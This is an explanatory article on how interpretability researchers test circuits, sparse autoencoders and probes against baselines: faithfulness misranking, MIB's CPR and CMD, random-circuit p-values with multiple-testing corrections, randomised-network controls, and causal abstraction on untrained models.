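Normalising the scores would not change the order of the two circuits in a pair, because both share the same full model and the same fully ablated model, so the formula rescales their scores equally. Switching to another measure of faithfulness did not reduce misranking. Under resampling, pairs of edited candidates across the 14 tasks had misranking rates of 3.7% for the divergence, 6.1% for the logit difference and 5.2% for the difference in probability.

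Random edits might produce circuits too strange for researchers to consider, so Geng and colleagues repeated the comparison with circuits found by four discovery algorithms. These were ACDC, two methods that estimate each edge's effect from gradients (EAP and EAP-IG), and one that learns which edges to keep (Edge-SP). On the four language-model tasks, under resampling, the worse of two circuits from the same algorithm had the better divergence score in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs. In those pairs, it was worse by only one or two points on average. Errors this small would seldom mislead anyone about whether a circuit works, but they could affect a close comparison between algorithms.

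Geng and colleagues attribute the errors to what they call context distortion. During the test, the components inside a circuit still compute, but some of their inputs are replacement values. A circuit may therefore score well because it works well with those replacements, rather than because it does what the full model does. To test this explanation, they took 100 pairs of circuits that faithfulness had misranked on both sets of prompts and restored the full model's original signals on some of the connections outside the circuits. In 96 pairs, they found a set of connections that, when restored, ranked the better circuit higher on both sets of prompts. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections they were sampling from was enough.

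This is good evidence that the replacement values contribute to the errors. The 96% is harder to interpret, because the search allowed up to 50 attempts per pair and Geng and colleagues don't report in the main text how often the same search would overturn a correct ranking. They also caution that a restored signal may supply information the circuit couldn't compute itself, so they present the procedure as a diagnosis, not a better score. Their behavioural test is also limited, because a circuit can give the model's answers without using the model's mechanism.

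### Averaging over circuit sizes

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, or MIB, deals with part of the problem by standardising the test. It fixes the counterfactual inputs for each task, so that competing methods face the same replacements. It also avoids relying on one circuit size. A discovery method supplies a series of circuits, from very small to the whole model, and MIB computes the normalised score at each size. If f(k) is the score of the circuit that keeps a share k of the model's edges, the two summary measures are

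CPR = ∫ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

with k running from 0 to 1. In practice, the calculation uses a limited number of sizes and approximates the area between them. CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is higher when small circuits already perform well. CMD, the integrated circuit–model distance, is lower when the circuits stay close to the full model, and 0 is a perfect match.

The two measures can rank two methods differently. Suppose one method's circuits recover 40%, 130% and 100% at three sizes, and another's recover 40%, 90% and 100%. Taking a plain average instead of the integral gives the first method the better CPR (0.90 against 0.77) and the second the better CMD (0.23 against 0.30). The first method's overshoot to 130% improves its CPR but worsens its CMD. CPR therefore suits a search for the components that help the model do the task, while CMD suits a search for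 everything that shapes its answer, including negative heads.

Reporting both measures removes the temptation to pick a flattering size or to count overshooting as success, but it doesn't settle where 0% should be. The fully ablated model's score is part of f(k), so the same CMD of 0.2 may represent a much larger error in logits on one task than on another. Within a single task, moving the 0% mark alone would leave the order of the methods unchanged, because they all share it. But a different ablation would also change every circuit's score, and the order could change. Fixed inputs make the results comparable, but they can't show that the chosen ablation addresses the right question. The misranking that Geng and colleagues found can also occur at any of the sizes in the average.

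Because CPR is an area, two methods can also have the same CPR when one finds good small circuits and the other finds only good large ones, even though a small circuit is far more useful as an explanation.

### The same zero point in sparse autoencoders

Researchers face an almost identical choice when they test how well a sparse autoencoder (SAE) preserves a model's behaviour. They replace the original activation with the SAE's reconstruction and measure the model's cross-entropy loss, which is lower when the model gives more probability to the token that actually comes next. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) defines the usual score, loss recovered, in a form equivalent to this:

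loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with reconstruction) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

An SAE that always outputs zeros scores 0%, and a perfect reconstruction scores 100%. The formula is the same as for the normalised circuit score, with the SAE in place of the circuit.

Zero ablation can be an extremely weak baseline because setting the residual stream to zero at one layer cuts the later layers off from everything the model has computed up to that point. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) warns that the resulting loss is so high that even a very poor reconstruction can score well. Its largest SAE, with 16 million latents, recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's loss by this measure. Yet with the reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's training compute. The compute comparison is more informative about the damage,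 but it requires knowing how loss falls as training compute grows.

The percentage recovered depends as much on where the SAE is spliced in as on the choice of ablation. Suppose that a model's original loss is 3.0 and that splicing in an SAE on the residual stream raises it to 3.3 (these figures are invented). If zeroing the residual stream raises the loss to 13, the SAE recovers 97%. An SAE on a single MLP that also raises the loss to 3.3 recovers only 40% if zeroing that MLP raises the loss to 3.5.

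*Gemma Scope* (2024), which presents a large collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, uses the raw increase in loss as its primary metric instead of dividing it by the increase from ablation. The raw increase was consistently higher for SAEs on the residual stream than for those on MLPs or attention layers. *Gemma Scope* conjectures that even small errors in the residual stream raise the loss considerably, while fairly large errors in one layer's output have little effect. It adds that mean-ablating the residual stream raises the loss far more than mean-ablating one layer. A percentage could therefore make the residual-stream SAEs look better than the others even though they raise the loss more. However, a small raw increase may only mean that the layer contributed little in the first place.

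Researchers have not settled on one ablation. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for SAEs, defines the score with zero ablation, and *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still applies zero ablation to the residual stream. Other researchers use mean ablation, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, warns that scores normalised in the two ways are not comparable. It also describes models trained on board games, where one type of SAE recovered more of the loss but another represented the state of the board as well or better, so a good score for preserved behaviour was a poor guide to the features themselves.

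## Does a circuit do better than random circuits of the same size?

If most sets of 26 heads in GPT-2 small could pick "Mary" over "John", a score of 87% would be unremarkable. Researchers can test this directly by scoring random circuits of the same size.

### From random circuits to a p-value

1. Score the reported circuit on a set of prompts, with a fixed choice of ablation.
2. Draw B random circuits with the same number of heads or edges.
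3. Score each random circuit on the same prompts with the same ablation.
4. Count k, the number of random circuits that score at least as well as the reported one, and compute

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

The null hypothesis is that the reported circuit is another random draw from the same source as the B random circuits. It is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all B + 1 circuits. Its chance of coming first is 1/(B + 1), and its chance of coming in the top three is 3/(B + 1). If two random circuits match or beat it, it ranks third, so p is 3/(B + 1). Both the 3 and the B + 1 include the reported circuit.

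Without the added 1, p would be zero whenever no random circuit did as well as the reported one. A p of zero would mean that a random circuit could never match it, which no finite number of draws can establish. With 100 draws, the smallest possible p is 1/101, or about 0.0099. Even a circuit that beats every random circuit needs at least 19 draws to reach the conventional threshold of 0.05.

The number of draws matters more when a study runs many tests. Suppose each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads is tested against a null distribution at the 0.05 threshold. If no head has a real effect and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one head passes by luck is above 99.9%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%. The threshold for each head becomes 0.05/144, which is 1/2,880, or about 0.00035. The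 smallest p-value that B draws can give is 1/(B + 1), so each head needs at least 2,879 draws. With 2,879 draws, a head that a single draw matches has a p-value of 2/2,880 and fails.

The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is more lenient. It limits the expected share of false positives among the heads that pass, instead of the chance of any false positive. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last position i at which the p-value is at most i × 0.05/144. Every head up to that position passes. With only 100 draws per head, a single head that beat all 100 would fail if no other head came close, but 29 such heads would all pass.

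Either correction should count every comparison the researcher made, including unreported ones. If someone tries five circuits and tests only the best, that circuit is more likely to look good by chance than one chosen in advance.

### What six published circuits passed

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) tested six circuits from earlier work. The Mary and John circuit and the greater-than circuit are in GPT-2 small. The Python documentation circuit and an induction circuit, which continues repeated text, are in small attention-only transformers. The other two are in synthetic transformers like those in Conmy and colleagues' tests, so the correct circuits are known.

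Three of the tests check whether a circuit meets an ideal.

- **Preservation.** On any given input, a perfect circuit should be as likely to outscore the full model as to score below it. A circuit fails if the data rule out a win rate between 40% and 60%.
- **Localisation.** Once the circuit is gone, the rest of the model should retain nothing relevant to the task, so its scores should be statistically independent of the full model's. Shi and colleagues measured the dependence between the two lists of scores, then shuffled one list repeatedly to see how much dependence arises by chance.
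- **Minimality.** Every edge in the circuit should matter more than an irrelevant edge would. To estimate the effect of an irrelevant edge, they added a random path to the circuit, removed one of the new edges and recorded the change in score. They repeated this 1,000 or 10,000 times, depending on the circuit. An edge counts as unnecessary if its effect clearly fails to exceed 90% of these reference effects.

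The minimality test supplies the reference that Wang and colleagues' 1% figure lacked.

| Circuit | Inputs on which it outscores the full model | Preservation | Localisation | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two synthetic circuits | None; scores are identical by design | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | 3% | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Mary and John | 24% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | 7% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
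| Python documentation | 10% | Fail | Fail | Pass |

All four circuits from trained models fail the preservation test, but the test counts only wins, not their size. A circuit that always trailed the model by a tiny amount would fail, and one that missed widely in both directions could pass. The failures therefore show that the circuits usually fall short of the model, but not by how much.

A pass also needs careful interpretation, because in all three tests a circuit passes unless the data reveal a flaw, so a small dataset or an insensitive test makes a pass more likely. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often the preservation and localisation tests miss a real flaw. The Bonferroni correction, which they applied across the edges of each circuit, makes the minimality test easier to pass because it requires stronger evidence to conclude that an edge is unnecessary.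 The Python documentation circuit's pass is also doubtful because the paper's appendix reports that fewer than half of the circuit's edges differ significantly from the reference edges.

Shi and colleagues also removed edges from circuits that had failed the minimality test, starting with the least important. The Mary and John circuit could lose about 20% of its edges with little effect on its faithfulness. The greater-than circuit could lose about 50%, even though Conmy and colleagues had already simplified it.

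### Against random circuits

Shi and colleagues then compared the four circuits from trained models with random ones. They built each random circuit by adding random walks from the model's input to its output until the circuit had enough edges, so every one had at least one unbroken route. They drew 100 random circuits for each comparison and varied the size.

Their test differs slightly from the formula above. It checks whether the reported circuit is more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits, and treats the number it beats as a binomial variable. With 100 draws, the circuit must beat at least 96 to pass at the 0.05 level. The p-value formula happens to give the same cut-off, since four losses make p equal to 5/101, or 0.0495. With 1,000 draws, the binomial test requires about 916 wins and the formula requires 951, because the binomial test checks whether the circuit is in the top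 tenth and the formula checks whether it is in the top twentieth.

The Mary and John and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. The other two beat random circuits containing 30% of the edges. A small circuit can beat one that contains nearly the whole model because random deletions easily break a mechanism. If each edge is kept with a probability of 0.9, the chance that all 68 edges of ACDC's greater-than circuit are kept is 0.9^68, or less than one in a thousand.

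Shi and colleagues predicted that if a circuit carries out the task, a random circuit would match it only when the random circuit contains the whole reported circuit. They compared how often random circuits matched each reported circuit with how often they contained it, and found broadly similar curves. The curves agreed more closely for induction than for Python documentation.

Tests of necessity gave less clear results. Removing each of the four circuits did more damage than removing random circuits of the same size from the rest of the model. When the random circuits could come from anywhere in the model, including the reported circuit, removing the Python documentation circuit no longer did clearly more damage than removing random ones. In the Mary and John task and the greater-than task, removing the reported circuit did more damage than removing the entire model when the replacement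 activations came from counterfactual inputs, but not when they were zeros. Shi and colleagues conclude that damage alone is not enough to judge a circuit, although they consider all four far from random.

### When ten draws are too few

*Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses this framework to check the circuits found by a new search method. Contextual decomposition splits an activation into the part that comes from a chosen head and everything else, then carries the split forward through the network's equations to estimate how much that head contributes to later heads. The search takes seconds, whereas ACDC often takes hours.

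The resulting circuits contained 0.4% of the available units for the Mary and John task, 5.5% for greater-than and 31.3% for Python documentation. The units were attention heads or, in the first task, heads at particular token positions. Hsu and colleagues drew random circuits from the full model, repeated the process 10 times and set the required win rate at 80%. They report that their circuits passed against random circuits of up to about 60% of the model's size in the first two tasks and 80% in the third. The abstract describes the circuits as "80% more faithful" than random ones, but the figure is the share of random circuits they beat, not the size of the difference in faithfulness.

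If the 10 repetitions mean ten random circuits at each size, the sample is too small for this test. A circuit with a true win rate of exactly 80% would win all ten comparisons with probability 0.8^10, or about 0.11. The p-value formula gives 1/11, or about 0.09, for ten wins out of ten. Both values are above 0.05, and the binomial test would need at least 14 random circuits to get below it. Hsu and colleagues also picked the most faithful circuit for each task from versions with different levels of detail, but did not select among random circuits in a comparable way.

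In a comparison that is more informative about quality, they added heads in order of estimated importance and tracked the normalised score as the circuit grew. Their method reached the full model's score with fewer heads than EAP, the gradient-based method. But the circuits earlier researchers had found by hand outperformed circuits of the same size from both methods. A circuit can therefore beat most random circuits and still be worse than a known alternative.

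### A test that all 75 circuits passed

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) applied a random baseline on a larger scale. They compared each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets containing the same number of edges, and every circuit beat all 100. The circuits came from five Pythia language models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on a task that requires copying from earlier text. For example, after A B C D, some unrelated words and then A B C again, the right answer is D. They sorted words into four bands by how often each occurs in the models' training data, and added a mixed control condition. They ran ACDC three times per condition in each model, with fresh words each time.

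A circuit that beats all 100 of its random circuits has a p-value of 1/101. None of the 75 circuits would pass a Bonferroni correction, which would require at least 1,499 draws per circuit. All of them would pass under Benjamini–Hochberg, because the largest p-value only has to be below 0.05. The Benjamini–Hochberg result is more sensible here, since it is implausible that all 75 circuits beat every random circuit by luck.

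The test can't distinguish better circuits from worse ones. All 75 circuits ranked above every random circuit they were compared with, even though their divergence from the full model ranged from 0.21 to 0.71. In the smallest model, a few circuits kept only about three-quarters of the model's accuracy, yet they scored the same on the test as circuits that kept nearly all of it. A pass shows that the search found edges that work together, but it is almost no evidence that a circuit is complete or free of unnecessary edges.

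The random sets were a weak baseline because Bayat Makou and colleagues drew their edges uniformly, without requiring them to connect. Copying D typically relies on two heads in sequence, as in the Dursley example, so a route from input to output needs three edges. The selected circuit in the largest model kept 2.6% of the edges. A uniform draw of that size would include all three edges of a given route with a probability of about 0.026³, or one in 57,000. The model has many possible routes, but a working circuit also needs several parts to be included together.

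The same study contains evidence that even carefully chosen edges can perform badly if they are poorly connected. EAP-IG estimates the importance of each edge separately, and the researcher keeps the edges with the highest scores. In the four larger models, these sets recovered only 2% to 15% of the model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits with the same number of edges recovered 79% to 99%. Bayat Makou and colleagues explain that the top-ranked edges need not form a connected circuit. Edges chosen uniformly at random are therefore unlikely to do well.

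Random sets are also at a disadvantage because nobody has optimised them. ACDC's circuits come from a long search, and the researchers chose its threshold after comparing 11 settings, while each random set is a single draw. Scoring the circuits on new prompts, as Bayat Makou and colleagues did, prevents a circuit from beating random sets merely because it fits the prompts used in the search, but it doesn't make the random sets any harder to beat.

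### Building stronger opponents

A better baseline uses random circuits that share every feature that could help the tested circuit perform well, except the one the claim is about. If the claim is that particular heads matter, the random circuits should have heads in the same layers as the tested circuit and connect the input to the output.

| Opponent | Explanation that a win counts against |
|---|---|
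| Same number of edges, drawn uniformly | Any set of this size would work |
| Same number of parts of each type in each layer | Only the location and type of the parts matter |
| Connected routes from input to output | Any unbroken route would work |
| The reported circuit with a few parts swapped | The exact choice of parts does not matter |
| The result of the same search on shuffled targets | The search can fit almost anything |

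Matching by layer matters because a head near the end of the network has fewer later components to compensate for its loss. A circuit with many late heads might beat uniformly drawn ones for that reason alone. Matching by type prevents a similar problem, since MLPs and attention heads may differ greatly in their average effect. Random walks guarantee a route but not a match in layers or types, so a researcher who wants both a route and a match has to discard the draws that don't match.

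Circuits with a few swapped parts, like those of Geng and colleagues, provide a much stricter comparison because they keep most of the original mechanism. If the reported circuit doesn't clearly outperform them, that may only mean the swapped parts were redundant. A similar problem arises when the reported circuit takes up a large share of the model, because many random circuits will then contain most of it. Shi and colleagues suggest adjusting the share of random circuits that the reported circuit must outperform to allow for this. If 5% of the random circuits contain the whole reported circuit, it is unreasonable to require it to outperform more than 95% of them.

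Repeating the search on shuffled targets controls for the effect of optimisation. For a method that uses right and wrong answers, the researcher would randomly reassign the answers to prompts, run the entire search again and score the resulting circuit on the shuffled task. Doing this many times shows how well the search can fit a task with no consistent rule. ACDC is usually run to match the full model's output and uses no labels, so the researcher would have to shuffle which output belongs to which prompt. In each repetition, the researcher should make every choice in the original search again, including the threshold.

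Computing time is the main obstacle. ACDC took about 447 GPU-hours to find the 75 circuits, or roughly six hours per circuit. At that rate, 100 shuffled searches would take about 600 GPU-hours for one circuit and nearly 45,000 for all 75. Connected and layer-matched circuits need no new search, because each draw only has to be scored. Shi and colleagues report that their software can evaluate hundreds of circuits in a few minutes on a single GPU, so there is little practical reason to use only uniform draws.

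### A good circuit need not be the only one

Even when the p-value is very small, many other circuits of the same size could perform as well as the reported one. GPT-2 small has about 3 × 10^28 possible sets of 26 heads. If only one set in a million performed as well, that would still be about 3 × 10^22 sets. Most would probably share important heads, but a random baseline cannot show whether they do, because it estimates only how rare good circuits are, not how many exist or how much they differ.

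The 75 copying circuits show how much good circuits can differ. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits from separate runs on the same frequency band had an average overlap (Jaccard index) of 0.39 to 0.79, depending on the model. The overlap between bands was slightly lower, at 0.37 to 0.76. This gap was statistically reliable in every model, but such a small difference doesn't establish that the models process rare and common words by different mechanisms.

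Further tests pointed to a shared mechanism. The researchers started with the edges common to all five conditions and added the edges found in only one band. This raised accuracy on that band by 12 to 76 percentage points, depending on the model, and the gains on the other bands were 81% to 97% as large. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by only one to three points. This is a fairer random baseline than the original because both sets of edges are added to the same connected core. It shows that the band-specific edges improve accuracy, but that the improvement is hardly specific to their band.

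In the four larger models, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the smaller core and the full circuits. When the researchers patched the residual stream at the final position from one prompt into another, these models gave the first prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, whether or not the two prompts came from the same band. Bayat Makou and colleagues call the misleading difference in structure "phantom specialization".

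A method that never detects different mechanisms would produce the same result, so they built a case where the mechanisms did differ. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt or recall a memorised answer, depending on the first token. In six of these models, ablation confirmed that the two rules relied on different groups of components. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.21 on average, not far above the 0.14 expected from their sizes alone, and the edges specific to one rule did not help on the other. The tests can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least in small models where the separation is clear.

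The evidence against specialisation by frequency is strong but incomplete. Circuits in the copying task had a small advantage of about two to three percentage points on their own band. This advantage disappeared under zero ablation, but zero ablation also reduced the three largest models to near-chance accuracy, which left little room for any advantage to appear. ACDC also made one decision per edge for all token positions, so its circuits could not show whether two bands used the same edge at different positions.

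A second task, subject-verb agreement, gave similar results. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested for an own-band advantage by relabelling the circuits in all 216 possible ways. The true labelling is one of the 216, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/216. One model reached this minimum, and its advantage of 1.9 percentage points remained significant after correction for testing five models. The other four showed no significant advantage.

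These results show that a search can return different sets of edges that perform the same function, but not that the model contains several independent mechanisms, each able to do the task alone. The circuits may be different samples from one redundant mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues note that only targeted ablation of multiple circuits could provide evidence specifically for independent mechanisms.

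## Does the method find the same thing in an untrained network?

For the randomised-model baseline, the researcher repeats the whole analysis on a network with random weights. This removes everything the model learned, some of which remains in random circuits taken from a trained model.

### From saliency maps to circuits

Adebayo and colleagues made this check well known with *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). A saliency map highlights the pixels that supposedly drove an image classifier's decision. Adebayo and colleagues randomised a classifier's weights layer by layer, starting from the output, and compared the maps before and after. The maps from some methods changed with the weights, but those from others, including guided backpropagation, stayed much the same even though the classifier could no longer recognise anything. These maps look convincing because they trace the outlines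 of objects, which an edge detector can do without any classifier.

Probes raise a further problem because a probe is itself trained. If it reads parts of speech from activations accurately, the activations may encode grammar, or the probe may have learned to recognise each word and recall its usual part of speech. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how far memorisation can go. They gave every word a random label, the same one wherever the word occurs, and trained a probe to predict these labels. Since the labels are arbitrary, the probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which label. The probe's selectivity is the gap between the two scores:

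selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Comparing probes by selectivity instead of accuracy can reverse a conclusion about where a network stores information. In ELMo, an early language model, probes on the first layer identified parts of speech slightly more accurately than probes on the second, but the second-layer probes were much more selective. A control task changes the labels but not the trained network, so it measures the capacity of the probe rather than the contribution of training.

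Conmy and colleagues also tested circuit-discovery algorithms on networks with randomised weights. This check matters because deleting connections changes what a network does, much as training would. A search that tries enough deletions might turn a network that can't do a task into one that partly can, then return the result as a circuit it had found.

### Probes on reinitialised models

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. Standard analyses of the time identified regions of the salmon's brain that predicted social emotions. The paper argues that interpretability has the same weakness, because saliency methods, probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of randomly initialised networks. It proposes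 applying each method to many randomised versions of the network and computing a p-value with the same formula as for random circuits.

The paper's appendix reports this test on three probing tasks. The first uses BERT, an older language model with 12 layers, and film reviews from IMDb. For each layer, the researchers averaged the activations over the text and trained a linear probe to tell positive reviews from negative ones. They did the same with reinitialised copies of BERT. Each probe used 1,000 sentences and ten-fold cross-validation, which means training on nine-tenths of the data, testing on the rest, and repeating until every example has been used for testing.

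Every layer of the trained BERT model beat random guessing by a large margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from the reinitialised models. Someone who compared BERT only with guessing would conclude that it represents sentiment at every layer, but would have to conclude the same about an untrained network.

But this doesn't establish that training taught BERT nothing about sentiment. The first version of the paper used 20 randomised models, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/21, or about 0.048, and a layer could reach the 0.05 threshold only by beating all 20. If only 2% of randomised models would match a layer, the chance that none of the 20 does is 0.98^20, or about 67%, so the test would miss that layer about one time in three.

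The revised version uses 100 randomised models and reaches the same conclusion. A layer can now pass even if up to four of them match it, and the layer in the example would pass about 95% of the time. This makes the null result considerably stronger, although 100 models are still too few for a Bonferroni correction across 12 layers, which would require at least 239.

The design may also hide real differences between the trained and randomised models. The probe had to fit 768 weights, one for each dimension of BERT's activations, from about 900 training examples, and a larger dataset might reveal an advantage for the trained model. Averaging over the text may also blur information that the trained model holds at particular words. The effect size relative to the randomised models rose clearly in the later layers, where one would expect any benefit of training to appear.

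In the second experiment, the probes predicted parts of speech for the words in 500 sentences of news text. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers, as in earlier work. Only these layers did significantly better than the randomised models, and their effect sizes were much smaller than against a baseline that always gives the most common tag. This makes the sentiment finding more credible, because it shows that the procedure doesn't reject every result.

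Dead-salmon artefacts can remain even when the null includes full reinitialisation, because a test at the 0.05 level lets through up to one in twenty by design. The first version of the paper claimed that none can remain, which is too strong.

### Why random networks are readable

Reinitialising BERT gives every word a random vector, but a word keeps the same vector wherever it occurs. If we ignore the later layers for a moment, the average over a review of n words is

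h = (1/n) Σ count(w) × e(w)

where e(w) is the vector for word w, and count(w) is how often the word occurs in the review. A linear probe takes the dot product of this average with its own weights u:

u · h = (1/n) Σ count(w) × [u · e(w)]

The probe therefore gives each word a score and averages the scores over the review. Training moves u towards values that give "wonderful" a positive score and "awful" a negative one. The labels supply all the information about sentiment, and the network only has to represent different words differently. With 768 dimensions, the probe can set the scores of up to 768 words independently, and it can find a workable compromise for a larger vocabulary. Counting good and bad words is a reasonable way to classify film reviews, so a probe on a random network should do well.

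The later layers don't erase this information, because each one adds its output to the residual stream and the original word vectors remain part of the sum. Random projections also roughly preserve the distances between points when there are enough dimensions, so texts with different words stay apart. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that a freshly initialised transformer almost surely gives different activations to different inputs, assuming unlimited numerical precision. So in principle a random network retains all the information in its input, though how easily a particular probe can read it varies.

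Word identity is also often enough to identify a part of speech. For example, "the" is always a determiner. But "run" can be a noun or a verb, depending on the context. Trained attention heads can bring in the relevant context, while random heads mix in other words whether or not they are relevant. This may be why the trained model had an advantage in its middle layers.

### Embeddings and coordinates

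The third experiment repeats part of a study by Gurnee and Tegmark, who looked for signs that language models represent the world. The researchers averaged Pythia-160M's activations over the tokens of a place name and trained a linear regression to predict the place's latitude and longitude from this average. The score is R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that the predictions account for. Always predicting the average location would score about zero.

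This time they left the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer) in place, and randomised only the transformer blocks, which contain the attention heads and MLPs. The embeddings alone reached an R² of about 0.45, roughly 100 standard deviations above random guessing. After they passed through randomised blocks, R² fell to about 0.38. In the trained model, the final layers did better than the randomised blocks by about 25 standard deviations. (The first version of the paper gave 0.12 for the embeddings yet described 0.38 as a decrease, which can't be right. The revised version prints 0.45.)

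The 100 is for the embeddings and the 25 is for the final layers, and each was divided by the spread of a different null distribution, so the figures don't show that a better baseline shrinks the effect from 100 to 25. A z-score of 25 also doesn't imply a large improvement. If the R² values from randomised blocks had a standard deviation of 0.004 (an invented figure), 25 standard deviations would be an R² gain of only 0.10. The paper describes the trained layers' improvement as slight, but it is reliable because the randomised models scored so similarly to one another.

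Much of the geographical information is therefore available before any attention head runs. This information is still learned, because training also produced the embeddings, but it may be little more than associations between pieces of names and regions. The trained blocks do add something. Randomising the embeddings as well would probably have lowered the null scores and made the final layers look better, but the comparison would no longer have isolated the blocks' contribution.

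### Choosing what to randomise

A reader who sees only "better than random" can't tell which of these comparisons a paper made.

| Randomised | Kept | What a better score indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Labels, shuffled across examples | Trained network and inputs | The activations have some relation to the labels |
| Labels, one random label per word | Trained network and word identities | The probe is not relying only on memorised words |
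| All weights | Architecture, inputs and labels | Training made the property easier to read |
| Transformer blocks | Trained embeddings, inputs and labels | The trained blocks add to what the embeddings provide |
| Orientation of the activations | Distances and angles between activations | Particular neurons matter, or later layers depend on the orientation |

Shuffled labels are a weak null for probes. A sentiment probe trained on shuffled labels can score above chance on new reviews only by luck, because the labels no longer match the reviews. A probe trained on an untrained BERT with the real labels would easily beat that baseline, since BERT's activations identify the words and the words predict sentiment. The comparison therefore doesn't separate what the network learned from what was in the text.

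*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also lists random rotations of a layer's activations, partially trained checkpoints and reinitialising a single block as possible nulls. Several of these need at most one forward pass, and none requires retraining the model when the method works on a finished network. But rotation is the wrong null for an ordinary linear probe. Training can rotate the probe's weights to match the rotated activations, so the null score would equal the real one even if the network had learned the property perfectly. Rotation is a sensible null for a claim about individual neurons, because it spreads each neuron's activity over many others.

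### Mapping an algorithm onto any network

Causal abstraction is a framework for testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm, which is a stronger claim than a probe can support. The researcher checks whether changing something inside the network has the same effect as changing the corresponding intermediate variable in the algorithm.

For the Mary and John task, Sutter and colleagues used an algorithm with one such variable, which records whether the names follow the pattern ABAB ("Mary and John … Mary gave a drink to") or ABBA ("Mary and John … John gave a drink to"). The algorithm outputs the second name for ABAB and the first for ABBA. If a researcher runs the algorithm on the ABBA sentence but sets the variable to ABAB, the answer changes from "Mary" to "John".

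An interchange intervention is meant to make the same change in the network, using activation patching to swap only the part of the activation that supposedly stores the pattern. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of these swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm.

The variable may not occupy a neat group of neurons, so the researcher first applies an alignment map φ, a reversible function that re-expresses the activation in new coordinates. Some of these coordinates are assigned to the variable. The edited activation is

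h_edited = φ⁻¹(φ(h_base), with the variable's coordinates taken from φ(h_source))

Here h_base comes from the sentence being edited and h_source from the other sentence. A common method, distributed alignment search, trains φ to make the network's answers match the algorithm's. Most researchers restrict φ to linear functions, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this.

Sutter and colleagues prove that without such a restriction, any algorithm for a task can be mapped onto any network that meets five conditions. The possible inputs must be countable, as strings of text are. Every layer must give different inputs different activations. For each possible output, every layer must have some activation that leads to it. The network must have enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps, and it must solve the task.

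The proof constructs a map that does the algorithm's work:

1. A countable set of inputs produces only a countable set of activations, but the real numbers are uncountable. There is therefore room for a map that gives each activation coordinates so distinctive that any single coordinate identifies it.
2. A swap combines coordinates from two inputs. Both sets still carry full information about where they came from, so the combination determines what the algorithm would answer.
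3. The network never produces this combination on an ordinary input, so φ⁻¹ can turn it into any unused activation. The map chooses one that makes the rest of the network give the algorithm's answer.

In this construction, the network only turns the chosen activation into an output. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting and stress that the proof doesn't guarantee that training would find such a map or that the map would work on new inputs.

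### What random models scored

The theorem doesn't cover random models, since they fail the fifth condition, but experiments show that they reach high scores anyway. A network can agree with an algorithm while failing the task because IIA counts only answers after a swap. If nothing is swapped, φ⁻¹ undoes φ exactly and the network gives its usual wrong answer. A swap creates a new activation, and a flexible map can learn to map it to one from which the rest of the network produces the right answer.

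Sutter and colleagues first tested a small three-layer network on a yes-or-no problem. The input is four vectors, and the answer is yes if the first two are equal and the last two are equal, or if neither pair is equal. The trained network was more than 99% accurate. With linear maps, the IIA of an algorithm that checks the two pairs separately fell sharply at the third layer, which suggested that this layer no longer stored the results of the two checks in an accessible form. With a flexible non-linear map, IIA was close to perfect at every layer, so the apparent location of the variables depended on the map.

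In an untrained version of the network, the most complex map reached an IIA above 80%. This was the best result from five random seeds, so it shows what the method can achieve rather than its typical performance. For an algorithm that copies the first vector and computes everything else in one step, IIA stayed near 50% even with non-linear maps. Further experiments suggested that the activations contained the necessary information but the map was not powerful enough to use it.

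The results for the Mary and John task were more extreme. Sutter and colleagues intervened at the middle layer of Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Non-linear maps reached 100% IIA on randomly initialised models of every size. After training, only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters could do the task, yet the algorithm could also be aligned with the two smaller ones. The two smaller models had lower IIA after training than before it, so subtracting the random model's score would give them a negative result. Their IIA may have fallen because the activations of small models become concentrated in a few directions late in training, which makes information harder for the map to reach.

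### Does restricting the maps help?

One response is to allow only simple maps, and Sutter and colleagues recommend linear ones when there is reason to think that the network stores the relevant features linearly. Their results for the largest Pythia model support this, because a high score with a linear map depended on what the network had learned. The model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. A non-linear map with eight layers had near-perfect IIA throughout training, even with the initial random weights. Linear maps came close to perfect IIA only in the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly in step with its ability to do the task.

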